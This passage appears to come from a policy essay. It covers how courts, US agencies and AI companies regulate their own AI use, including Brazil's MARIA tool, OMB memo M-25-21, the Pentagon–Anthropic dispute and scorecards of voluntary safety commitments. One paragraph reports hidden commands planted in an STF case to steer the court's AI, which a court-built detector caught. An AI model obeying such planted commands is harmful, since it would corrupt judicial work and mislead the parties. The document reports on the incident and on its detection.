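MARIA is short for a Portuguese phrase meaning "support module for drafting with artificial intelligence". When the tool launched in December 2024, Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that it could draft the headnote that sums up a justice's vote and write reports summarising certain appeals. Itabira Online adds that it can suggest responses to the petitions that open constitutional complaints. In such a complaint, a party typically asks the STF to enforce one of its own rulings that a lower court has disregarded.

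Accounts of who built the tool differ. Canalli says Microsoft and the consultancy EloGroup built it using a language model from Meta. *Modelos de linguagem generativa e a prática decisória no STF* (Gonçalves, 2026) traces it to Galileu, a system from a regional labour court in southern Brazil. Correio da Manhã quotes Barroso as saying the STF's own teams developed the headnote function. All three may be right about different parts of the tool.

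The annex to Resolution 615 lists five high-risk purposes, AR1 to AR5, and eight low-risk ones, BR1 to BR8. The high-risk list includes weighing evidence (AR2) and reaching conclusions about how a law or precedent applies to particular facts (AR4). The low-risk list includes summarising documents (BR1), producing supporting text for judicial acts (BR4), and polishing work a person has already done or preparing for a high-risk task (BR5). The table applies these lists to MARIA as if the STF had to follow them.

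| Function | Argument for low risk | Argument for high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Headnote for a justice's vote | It summarises what the justice has already written (BR1, BR5) | Lawyers rely on headnotes, and one that states the ruling too broadly alters its meaning, which BR5 does not allow |
| Report on an appeal | It summarises documents under human supervision (BR1) | Choosing which facts and arguments to include can steer the conclusion (AR4) |
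| Suggested response to a complaint | It is supporting text that the justice controls (BR4) | It applies a precedent to the facts of a case (AR4) |

The headnotes are probably low-risk and the reports arguably so, but the responses to complaints are much harder to classify. For example, a delivery company might complain to the STF that a labour court had treated one of its contractors as an employee, contrary to an STF precedent on outsourcing. If MARIA used the petition to draft a response in which the precedent applies and the company wins, that would look like a conclusion about precedent and facts, which is what AR4 describes.

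The STF could reply that the justice makes the decision and MARIA only supplies wording. BR4 does cover supporting text, but only if the judge supervises it, produces the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. MARIA therefore fits BR4 if the justice reads the petition, decides that the company should win and then asks it to draft the reasons. It does not fit if it proposes the outcome and the justice then edits the text, because the justice's instructions should have come first. Human review alone does not keep a tool off the high-risk list, which also covers systems that merely support a person in the listed activities.

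BR5 gives courts an easier way to avoid the high-risk classification. It treats preparation for a high-risk task as low-risk, and almost any draft is preparation for a decision. A court could therefore put most of its drafting tools on the low-risk list by calling them preparatory. The committee could disagree only if it noticed the classification.

A high rating would bring extra paperwork and also restrict the choice of model, because Articles 19 and 20 forbid using private or external generative models for high-risk purposes. If MARIA runs on Meta's model, the STF would have to replace the model or argue that it is no longer private or external once built into the court's own system. Even an honest court in that position has a strong reason to prefer the lower rating.

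Master's students at the University of Brasília, most of them staff of the STF and other high courts, compared appeal decisions drafted by language models with the STF's real ones. They did not test MARIA. Gonçalves, who took part in the project, reports fellow student Victor Porto's results for 15 appeals. The drafts contained fabrications in 12 appeals and strayed improperly into the merits in 11, and only one fully matched the court's conclusion. The project used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o1, models from 2024 that are far weaker than today's, so these error rates are out of date. Anyone with the files of closed cases could still use the same method to test MARIA without touching a pending case.

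In September 2026 the STF found hidden commands in a case that were meant to influence its AI. iG (2026) reports that a tool built by the court's technology staff detected the attempt, and that Justice Cristiano Zanin ordered an investigation. The court notified the bar association and federal prosecutors, according to Justiça em Foco's *Supremo identifica uso de comandos ocultos para influenciar IA em processo* (2026). Whoever planted the commands evidently believed the AI's output could affect the case, which suggests that the AI does more than clerical work.

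The court's own check worked this time, but the bar and the prosecutors deal with misconduct and crime, not with weaknesses in the court's software. If such an attack had damaged another court's system or service, that court would have had to report what happened, the causes and the corrective measures to the AI committee within 72 hours, whereas the STF could choose whom to tell and what to tell them.

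### Compliance so far

The CNJ published the resolution in the official gazette on 14 March 2025, and it came into force 120 days later, in July. Courts had twelve months from publication, until 14 March 2026, to make existing systems comply. The resolution sets no fixed penalty for missing that deadline.

When the CNJ approved the rules, 62 courts were using 63 AI systems, mostly to find and group similar cases and to classify documents, according to Itabira Online. Some courts have since written their own rules. The electoral court of the north-eastern state of Piauí (TRE-PI) issued its *Resolução nº 516, de 17 de dezembro de 2025* (2025) three months before the deadline, at the request of its own technology department. Such local rules show that a court has taken notice of the CNJ's resolution, but not that its AI systems comply with it.

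Little public evidence shows how many courts met the deadline or what the committee did about those that missed it. At the turn of 2026, Barroso and Mello still said the resolution's effectiveness would have to be monitored in practice. The resolution requires two publications that should help: a public list of the courts' AI applications with their risk ratings, and an annual report from the committee that must include audit results.

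The number of systems on Sinapses would be weak evidence of compliance, since each court enters its own ratings and unregistered systems don't appear. The number of ratings the committee has changed would be more useful. If it has changed none after several years, the courts may be rating their systems well, or the committee may not be checking them. An external auditor could determine which by reviewing a random sample.

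### Top courts elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act makes a narrower exception. Article 74(9) appoints the European Data Protection Supervisor to oversee the EU's own institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial capacity. The Act's duties still apply to the court's judicial work, but this supervisor cannot enforce them. The court has a similar exception in data protection, and in 2019 it set up a committee of its own members to supervise that area. People can complain to the committee, but it is part of the court.

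In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India issued an AI policy for the district courts beneath it. The policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide cases, requires courts to record each use of AI tools, and makes violations subject to disciplinary action. It is stricter than Brazil's resolution on all three points. The High Court is not India's highest court, but it heads the administration of Kerala's courts, and the policy does not cover its own judges.

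The arrangement in the United States resembles Brazil's most closely. The chief justice chairs the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. In July 2025 the judiciary's administrative office sent those courts interim guidance on AI, but the guidance does not govern the Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Roberts explained in his 2011 annual report, in a discussion of judicial ethics, that the Conference exists to manage the lower courts and has no mandate to make rules for other bodies. In both countries, the same person chairs the body that makes the rules and presides over the court exempt from them. The American guidance is mostly advice, however, so the Supreme Court avoids fewer obligations by being exempt than Brazil's highest court does.

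### Judging one's own cause

The maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause (*nemo iudex in sua causa*) counts against all these exemptions. In an English case of 1610, Sir Edward Coke objected that London's College of Physicians could fine unlicensed doctors and keep half the money. The STF collects no fines through MARIA, but it still has an interest in the tool. MARIA helps with a backlog that the public blames on the court, and a finding that it is risky would bring delay, expense and embarrassment. The court also holds others to account for their use of AI. Barroso and Mello report that in June 2025 one of its panels treated it as bad faith when a lawyer cited non-existent decisions that unsupervised AI had produced.

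In a 2012 article, "Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa", the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule criticized the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause. He regards it as a half-truth because constitutions often give institutions that role, sometimes rightly. Members of the US Congress set their own pay and decide disputes over their own elections, and federal judges have ruled on judicial salaries because no disinterested judge was available. Vermeule argues that impartiality is one good among several, and that designers of institutions may have to trade it against expertise or independence.

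Judicial independence is a strong reason to exempt the STF. The federal government is constantly a party to cases before the court, and a ministry with control over the software that summarises appeals could influence how the justices see cases against the government. Even a well-meant order to withdraw MARIA could slow the court down at a moment that suited the government. The CNJ would be a safer supervisor than a ministry, but it would be a weak outside check because the STF's president chairs it and the STF reviews its decisions.

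Vermeule's argument does not justify a blanket exemption, because if impartiality has to be weighed against other goods, it has to be weighed separately for each rule. Letting an outside committee decide which tools the justices may use would threaten their independence, but listing MARIA on Sinapses with a description and a reasoned risk rating would not, nor would reporting incidents within 72 hours. The current exemption covers all of these because in 2005 the STF was deciding a question of hierarchy and had no reason to distinguish between kinds of rules.

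A second defence is that a chain of checkers has to end somewhere, and a supreme court seems a natural place, as systems theory loosely suggests. But checks can run in a circle. In Brazil, the Senate can remove STF justices, and the STF tries senators accused of crimes. The Federal Court of Accounts audits the STF's spending, and the STF can review the auditors' decisions. The justices have kept their independence under both arrangements, so the need to end the chain somewhere is a poor reason for keeping outsiders away from their software.

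The best candidate for such a check is a test on closed cases, like the one in Brasília. An outside team would compare MARIA's summaries and suggestions with the files and the final decisions, and publish the error rates. It could not order any change, and the justices would keep control of every pending case. The team would need access to confidential material, and someone other than the court would have to choose its members, perhaps the universities or the Federal Court of Accounts. The STF could invite such a test now, but it could also withdraw the invitation if the results were bad. A legal duty to allow the test would be more reliable, and Congress could create one. A general AI bill had passed the Senate and was before the lower house when Barroso and Mello wrote. If anyone challenged such a duty as an attack on judicial independence, the STF would decide the case.

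## The United States government as an AI user: waivers and the national security exclusion

The main exemption from the United States government's AI rules depends on what the AI is for, whereas Brazil's highest court is exempt from the judiciary's AI rules because of its rank. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, writes the rules for civilian uses, and on paper they bind the White House too. They do not apply to AI in national security systems such as weapons and spying tools, where the military and the intelligence agencies largely regulate themselves.

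Eleven federal agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023, according to a July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

### How agencies govern their own AI

OMB's director, Russell Vought, set out the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety, or access to jobs, housing and public services. A system can be high-impact even if a person reviews its output. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants.

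An agency must take seven precautions with each high-impact system: test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer those affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

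The agency decides which of its systems are high-impact. An official who thinks that a system on the list does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can disagree. OMB sees the explanation if it asks. But the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official who decides that a system merely assists with a decision may conclude that the list does not apply to it.

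In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency in a hurry to hire has an incentive to read "supports" broadly. Suppose 2,000 people apply for ten jobs, and a personnel officer reads only the 50 applications that a model scored highest. The score alone decides the outcome for the other 1,950 applicants, but the agency could say that the model only supports the evaluation because the officer chooses whom to hire. Brazil's courts can avoid requirements in a similar way by calling a drafting tool "preparatory".

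The Chief AI Officer can also waive a precaution for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the precaution would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. The officer has to do far more than the hospital's medical director did to raise the limit on missed emergencies, but OMB does not have to approve the waiver.

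Chief AI Officers also have conflicting roles. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), they are to be "change agents and AI advocates", yet they decide when a safety test is too much of an obstacle to their agency's use of AI.

Pilot projects are exempt from the seven precautions if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no maximum for either. The agency must still apply the precautions where practicable.

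Much of this system dates from the Biden administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that M-25-21 kept the earlier waiver process and the main precautions. The new administration wanted faster adoption and could have dropped these limits, so keeping them is some evidence against the expectation that limits loosen when pressure eases. M-25-21 has also lasted. A presidential order of June 2026 cites it as the model for rules on national security systems, and the personnel office was still applying its categories in August.

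### What agencies did by the deadline

In April 2026 reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. The table gives some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | It reported on every required precaution. It had retired four other systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. |
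| Labor | 1 | It said it had complied. |
| NASA | 1 | It said safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed no completed independent review and unfinished monitoring plans. |
| State | 2 | Its inventory gave no appeal process for either. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | It had not yet met all the requirements, and it had relabelled another system as not high-impact. |
| Energy | None deployed | It had relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses. |
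| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | They had posted no new inventory and did not answer the reporters. |

The agencies without an update include some whose AI affects people most. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and check their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days may have caused part of the department's delay, but the department had known the deadline for a year.

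Agencies hardly used waivers. The Energy Department had one of the few, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had not classed that tool as high-impact. Relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than waiving a precaution, since it needs no annual renewal and removes all seven precautions at once. It can also be correct. The two systems the Energy Department relabelled were Microsoft office assistants, which may never have been a principal basis for anything important. Checking this requires knowing how staff use them, and OMB mostly knows what agencies report. An earlier FedScoop review of agencies' plans found that agencies differed in how thoroughly they decided what was high-impact.

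Even a completed inventory shows only that an agency has filled in the fields. In January 2026 the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal system for tracking the patient-safety risks of its generative AI chat tools. Inspectors general are auditors who work inside a department but can report to Congress as well as to its head. Three months later the department told the reporters that it had complied with M-25-21. Both statements may be true, because a chat tool that a doctor uses for notes may not count as high-impact. If so, the high-impact category leaves out a risk that the auditors thought serious.

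M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by an agency's AI system cannot sue the agency under it. They would have to rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

### The national security exclusion

M-25-21 does not cover AI when it is a component of a national security system. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition as covering federal information systems that involve intelligence, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. The memo can therefore cover a language model when it helps process pension claims but not when the same model helps pick targets.

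Two further exceptions apply outside such systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to take the seven precautions, even when they use AI to screen job applicants. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses of AI, so the public cannot see which ones it treats as high-impact.

The best known of the Pentagon's own rules is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers autonomous weapons from design to use. When the Department of Defense updated the directive in January 2023, it said that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

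A 2024 Biden administration framework for other national security AI banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required precautions for high-impact ones. President Trump rescinded the underlying memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The replacement memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered new rules for AI in national security systems and a new version of Directive 3000.09, both within 90 days. The rules were to follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", and a classified annex was to cover sensitive matters. The deadline fell in early September, but public reporting does not show whether the Pentagon met it.

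The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Biden memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum still requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed these assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism has some merit, because the memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" adds little to the laws that already forbid it.

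GAO's audit of October 2026 gives the best public evidence of how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that has overseen responsible AI there since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished and that its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. Officials acknowledged that some projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that use AI to recognise targets.

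The European Union and South Korea make similar exceptions. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act applies when an army lends its image-recognition system to the police to find a burglar. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also excludes AI that serves only defence or national security.

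The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. The exemption does not assign anyone to check whether a state meets this condition. People in Europe can still take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that the United Kingdom's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy.

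### Can a supplier limit the state?

When a government buys its AI, the company that supplies it may also be able to limit how the government uses it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how effective such a check is. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms and the following dates from the appeals court's opinion.

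In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

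Amodei argued at the time that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI can assemble scattered data, much of which the government may lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of a person's life. "Any lawful use" would permit that. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide, and that a private company should not add limits that Congress had not imposed.

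The department also had a practical worry that a model's maker might change it or switch it off during an operation, when soldiers depend on it. Wanting assurance against this is reasonable, but it does not require unlimited use. A contract could forbid Anthropic to alter the model without notice and still rule out certain uses.

Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts. A federal court in California ruled for the company over a parallel designation under a different law, which the court regarded as retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against the company, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law, and it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be such a risk.

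On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

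The appeals ruling affects every supplier. Almost any company that updates its software can influence how that software works, so if that ability is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government can choose which suppliers to exclude. The government may have good reasons in a particular case, but the ruling makes those reasons harder for a court to question.

Trump's June memorandum had turned the department's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two presidential advisers but not to the public.

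Even a supplier that wins in court is a weak check on the government, which can buy from a competitor instead. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. A supplier can also loosen its terms, as Anthropic had already done for national security customers. Anthropic's refusal did make public a question that would otherwise have stayed in a contract, which put Congress in a better position to take it up.

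### Secrecy, speed and democratic responsibility

Governments have three main reasons to keep national security AI out of the ordinary rules. A public list of targeting systems would help an enemy evade them. A military unit under attack may not have time for an impact assessment. And an elected president and his officials, not outside auditors, answer for the use of force.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep the results of a check from the public, but auditors with security clearances can still carry out the check. GAO examined AI weapons projects and published its main findings without revealing how to evade the weapons. The need for speed justifies waivers in emergencies, which M-25-21 already allows. But an oversight office set up in 2022 had three staff in 2026, and the need for speed does not explain that.

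Democratic responsibility is the strongest of the three reasons. If a company or a panel of experts could veto a weapon, voters could not remove them for a bad decision. But members of Congress are elected too, and voters cannot judge a president's use of AI if they know nothing about it. The argument supports leaving the final decision with elected leaders, but it does not justify keeping the evidence from Congress.

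Courts can review secret programmes only if somebody can bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance programme because they had not shown that it was likely to catch their own communications. Anthropic could sue because it had received a letter naming it, but a person singled out for surveillance by an AI system usually receives no notice. The evidence may also disappear. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, and agencies may destroy some short-lived AI records once they no longer need them.

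Inspectors general can see secret material, but their independence has limits. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The defence secretary can also cite national security to stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, though he must give Congress his reasons.

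Congress has the strongest powers. It already requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. One week after Trump ordered the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Statutes and budgets bind the Pentagon, unlike letters. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has approved rules on both subjects. They would need to pass both houses to become law. Congress could also withhold money for an AI weapon until cleared testers from outside the programme had examined it. The president would still decide whether to use the weapon.

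## The 2023 White House commitments: promises scored against public evidence

Washington has also asked AI developers to regulate themselves. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, were to:

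1. have staff and outside experts attack the models to find dangers ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run a copy);
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, such as watermarks;
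6. publish what the models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about the technology.

The White House created no body to monitor the commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until laws on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, while the September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Each company could therefore decide which models the promises covered, whether it had kept them and when to stop. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise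 as vague as "protecting children".

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They read policies, model reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

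Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

One indicator under the third commitment covers the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program" to identify employees who might steal model weights. Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that it has such a programme. Amazon scored 0 because the team found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model, although Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may well monitor for insider threats. The team could not test either company's security, so Anthropic's score does not show that its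 programme works.

The average company scored 52%, according to the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, though other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's text gives Palantir zero on this measure, but its tables give the company full marks. If the tables are right, the average is still only 23%, and ten companies scored zero.

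The best result, 92% for watermarking, is high partly because companies whose models make no sound or images received the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26 (77%) instead of 24 out of 30 (80%). No company scored on helping citizens understand the technology, though all 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

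The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The study suggests that the early signatories' business practices may already have suited the commitments. If so, their high scores may reflect what they would have done anyway. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether the promises changed their behavior.

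### Disclosure and conduct

The study measures what a company has publicly disclosed about keeping its promises, and the company's conduct may be better or worse than its disclosures suggest. Anthropic, for example, probably doesn't let every employee download its model weights, but it scored 0 on limiting access to them because its policy mentioned access controls without specifically mentioning weights.

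Scorers can also overlook documents. The team modelled its method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier ranking of AI developers. According to a critique on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, that index rated the open model BLOOM-Z as lacking transparency while ignoring much of the model's documentation.

Scores that are too high are more worrying than scores that are too low. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

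Some companies also claimed more than the team would accept. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the team read the promise as covering information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws but did not say that these covered its AI. Each company read its promise to fit what it already did, as systems theory and the economic explanation would both predict.

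Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company's disclosures may not reflect its conduct. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing that it had. They still think it is appropriate to judge public promises by public evidence, especially as the companies say they support transparency, and fair because companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. They concede that secrecy about security can be legitimate, but at least one company met every indicator on model weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

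This is a good defence of the study as a test of whether the public can tell if companies kept their word, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether the weights are safe. A company can also raise its score by writing a policy document and changing nothing else. The study's main remedy is to require evidence from the start. It recommends that future commitments state what counts as fulfilment, and suggests that companies report after six months what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

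### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

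The evidence is broader than in the White House study and includes news reports, lawsuits, safety tests of the models and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers also judged how good a practice was, whereas the White House study mostly recorded whether a company had described it. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

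| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
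| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Even broader evidence depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely publish enough about it. Companies also did worst on this promise in the White House study, so the public cannot learn from either project how hard it would be to steal a leading model.

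The reviewers also found almost no independent review of the companies' own safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testing ended after staff had been using the model widely, so the testers could not have prevented harm from that early use.

The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on its competitors, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors do less. This finding is more reliable than most of the grades because anyone can compare the old and new wording without trusting the company.

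The companies have a serious argument for such conditions, which is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But if every developer waits for the others, none of them stops, and the reviewers warned of a race to the bottom. A company can still do more than it promised, as Anthropic did when it paused the general release of its new advanced models in November 2026.

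The grades warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns. The institute's views also affect the indicators. On one, companies earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that runs excellent tests could still lose credit for opposing a ban. On another, they earn credit for answering the institute's own survey.

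Readers cannot tell how much this matters, because each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The White House study was more open. It published every score with a reason and reported how often the scorers disagreed.

Mistral, which releases its models' weights and came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that do so because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Outsiders can test such a model directly, which is better evidence than a company's own report. But users can also remove its safeguards, and Mistral has not published a safety framework explaining how it deals with that.

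Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He cited the growing number of companies that take part, but this shows that they are disclosing more, not that they are acting more safely.

### Two studies that measured outcomes

Researchers have tested self-regulation by looking at what companies did in older industries. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. In 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. A chapter by Nash for the US National Academies reports that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries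 that citizens and the government distrust. This supports Teubner's view that self-restraint needs outside pressure.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme made plants cleaner. It compared thousands of plants owned by members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that American law requires factories to report each year. It accounted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and type of production. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

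The comparison with non-members was essential because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that this was mainly due to public pressure and more efficient production. In a study of members alone, the improvement could have looked like an effect of Responsible Care.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme.

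The association later tightened the programme and added outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King reports that members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern, which can benefit investors even if the plants are no safer.

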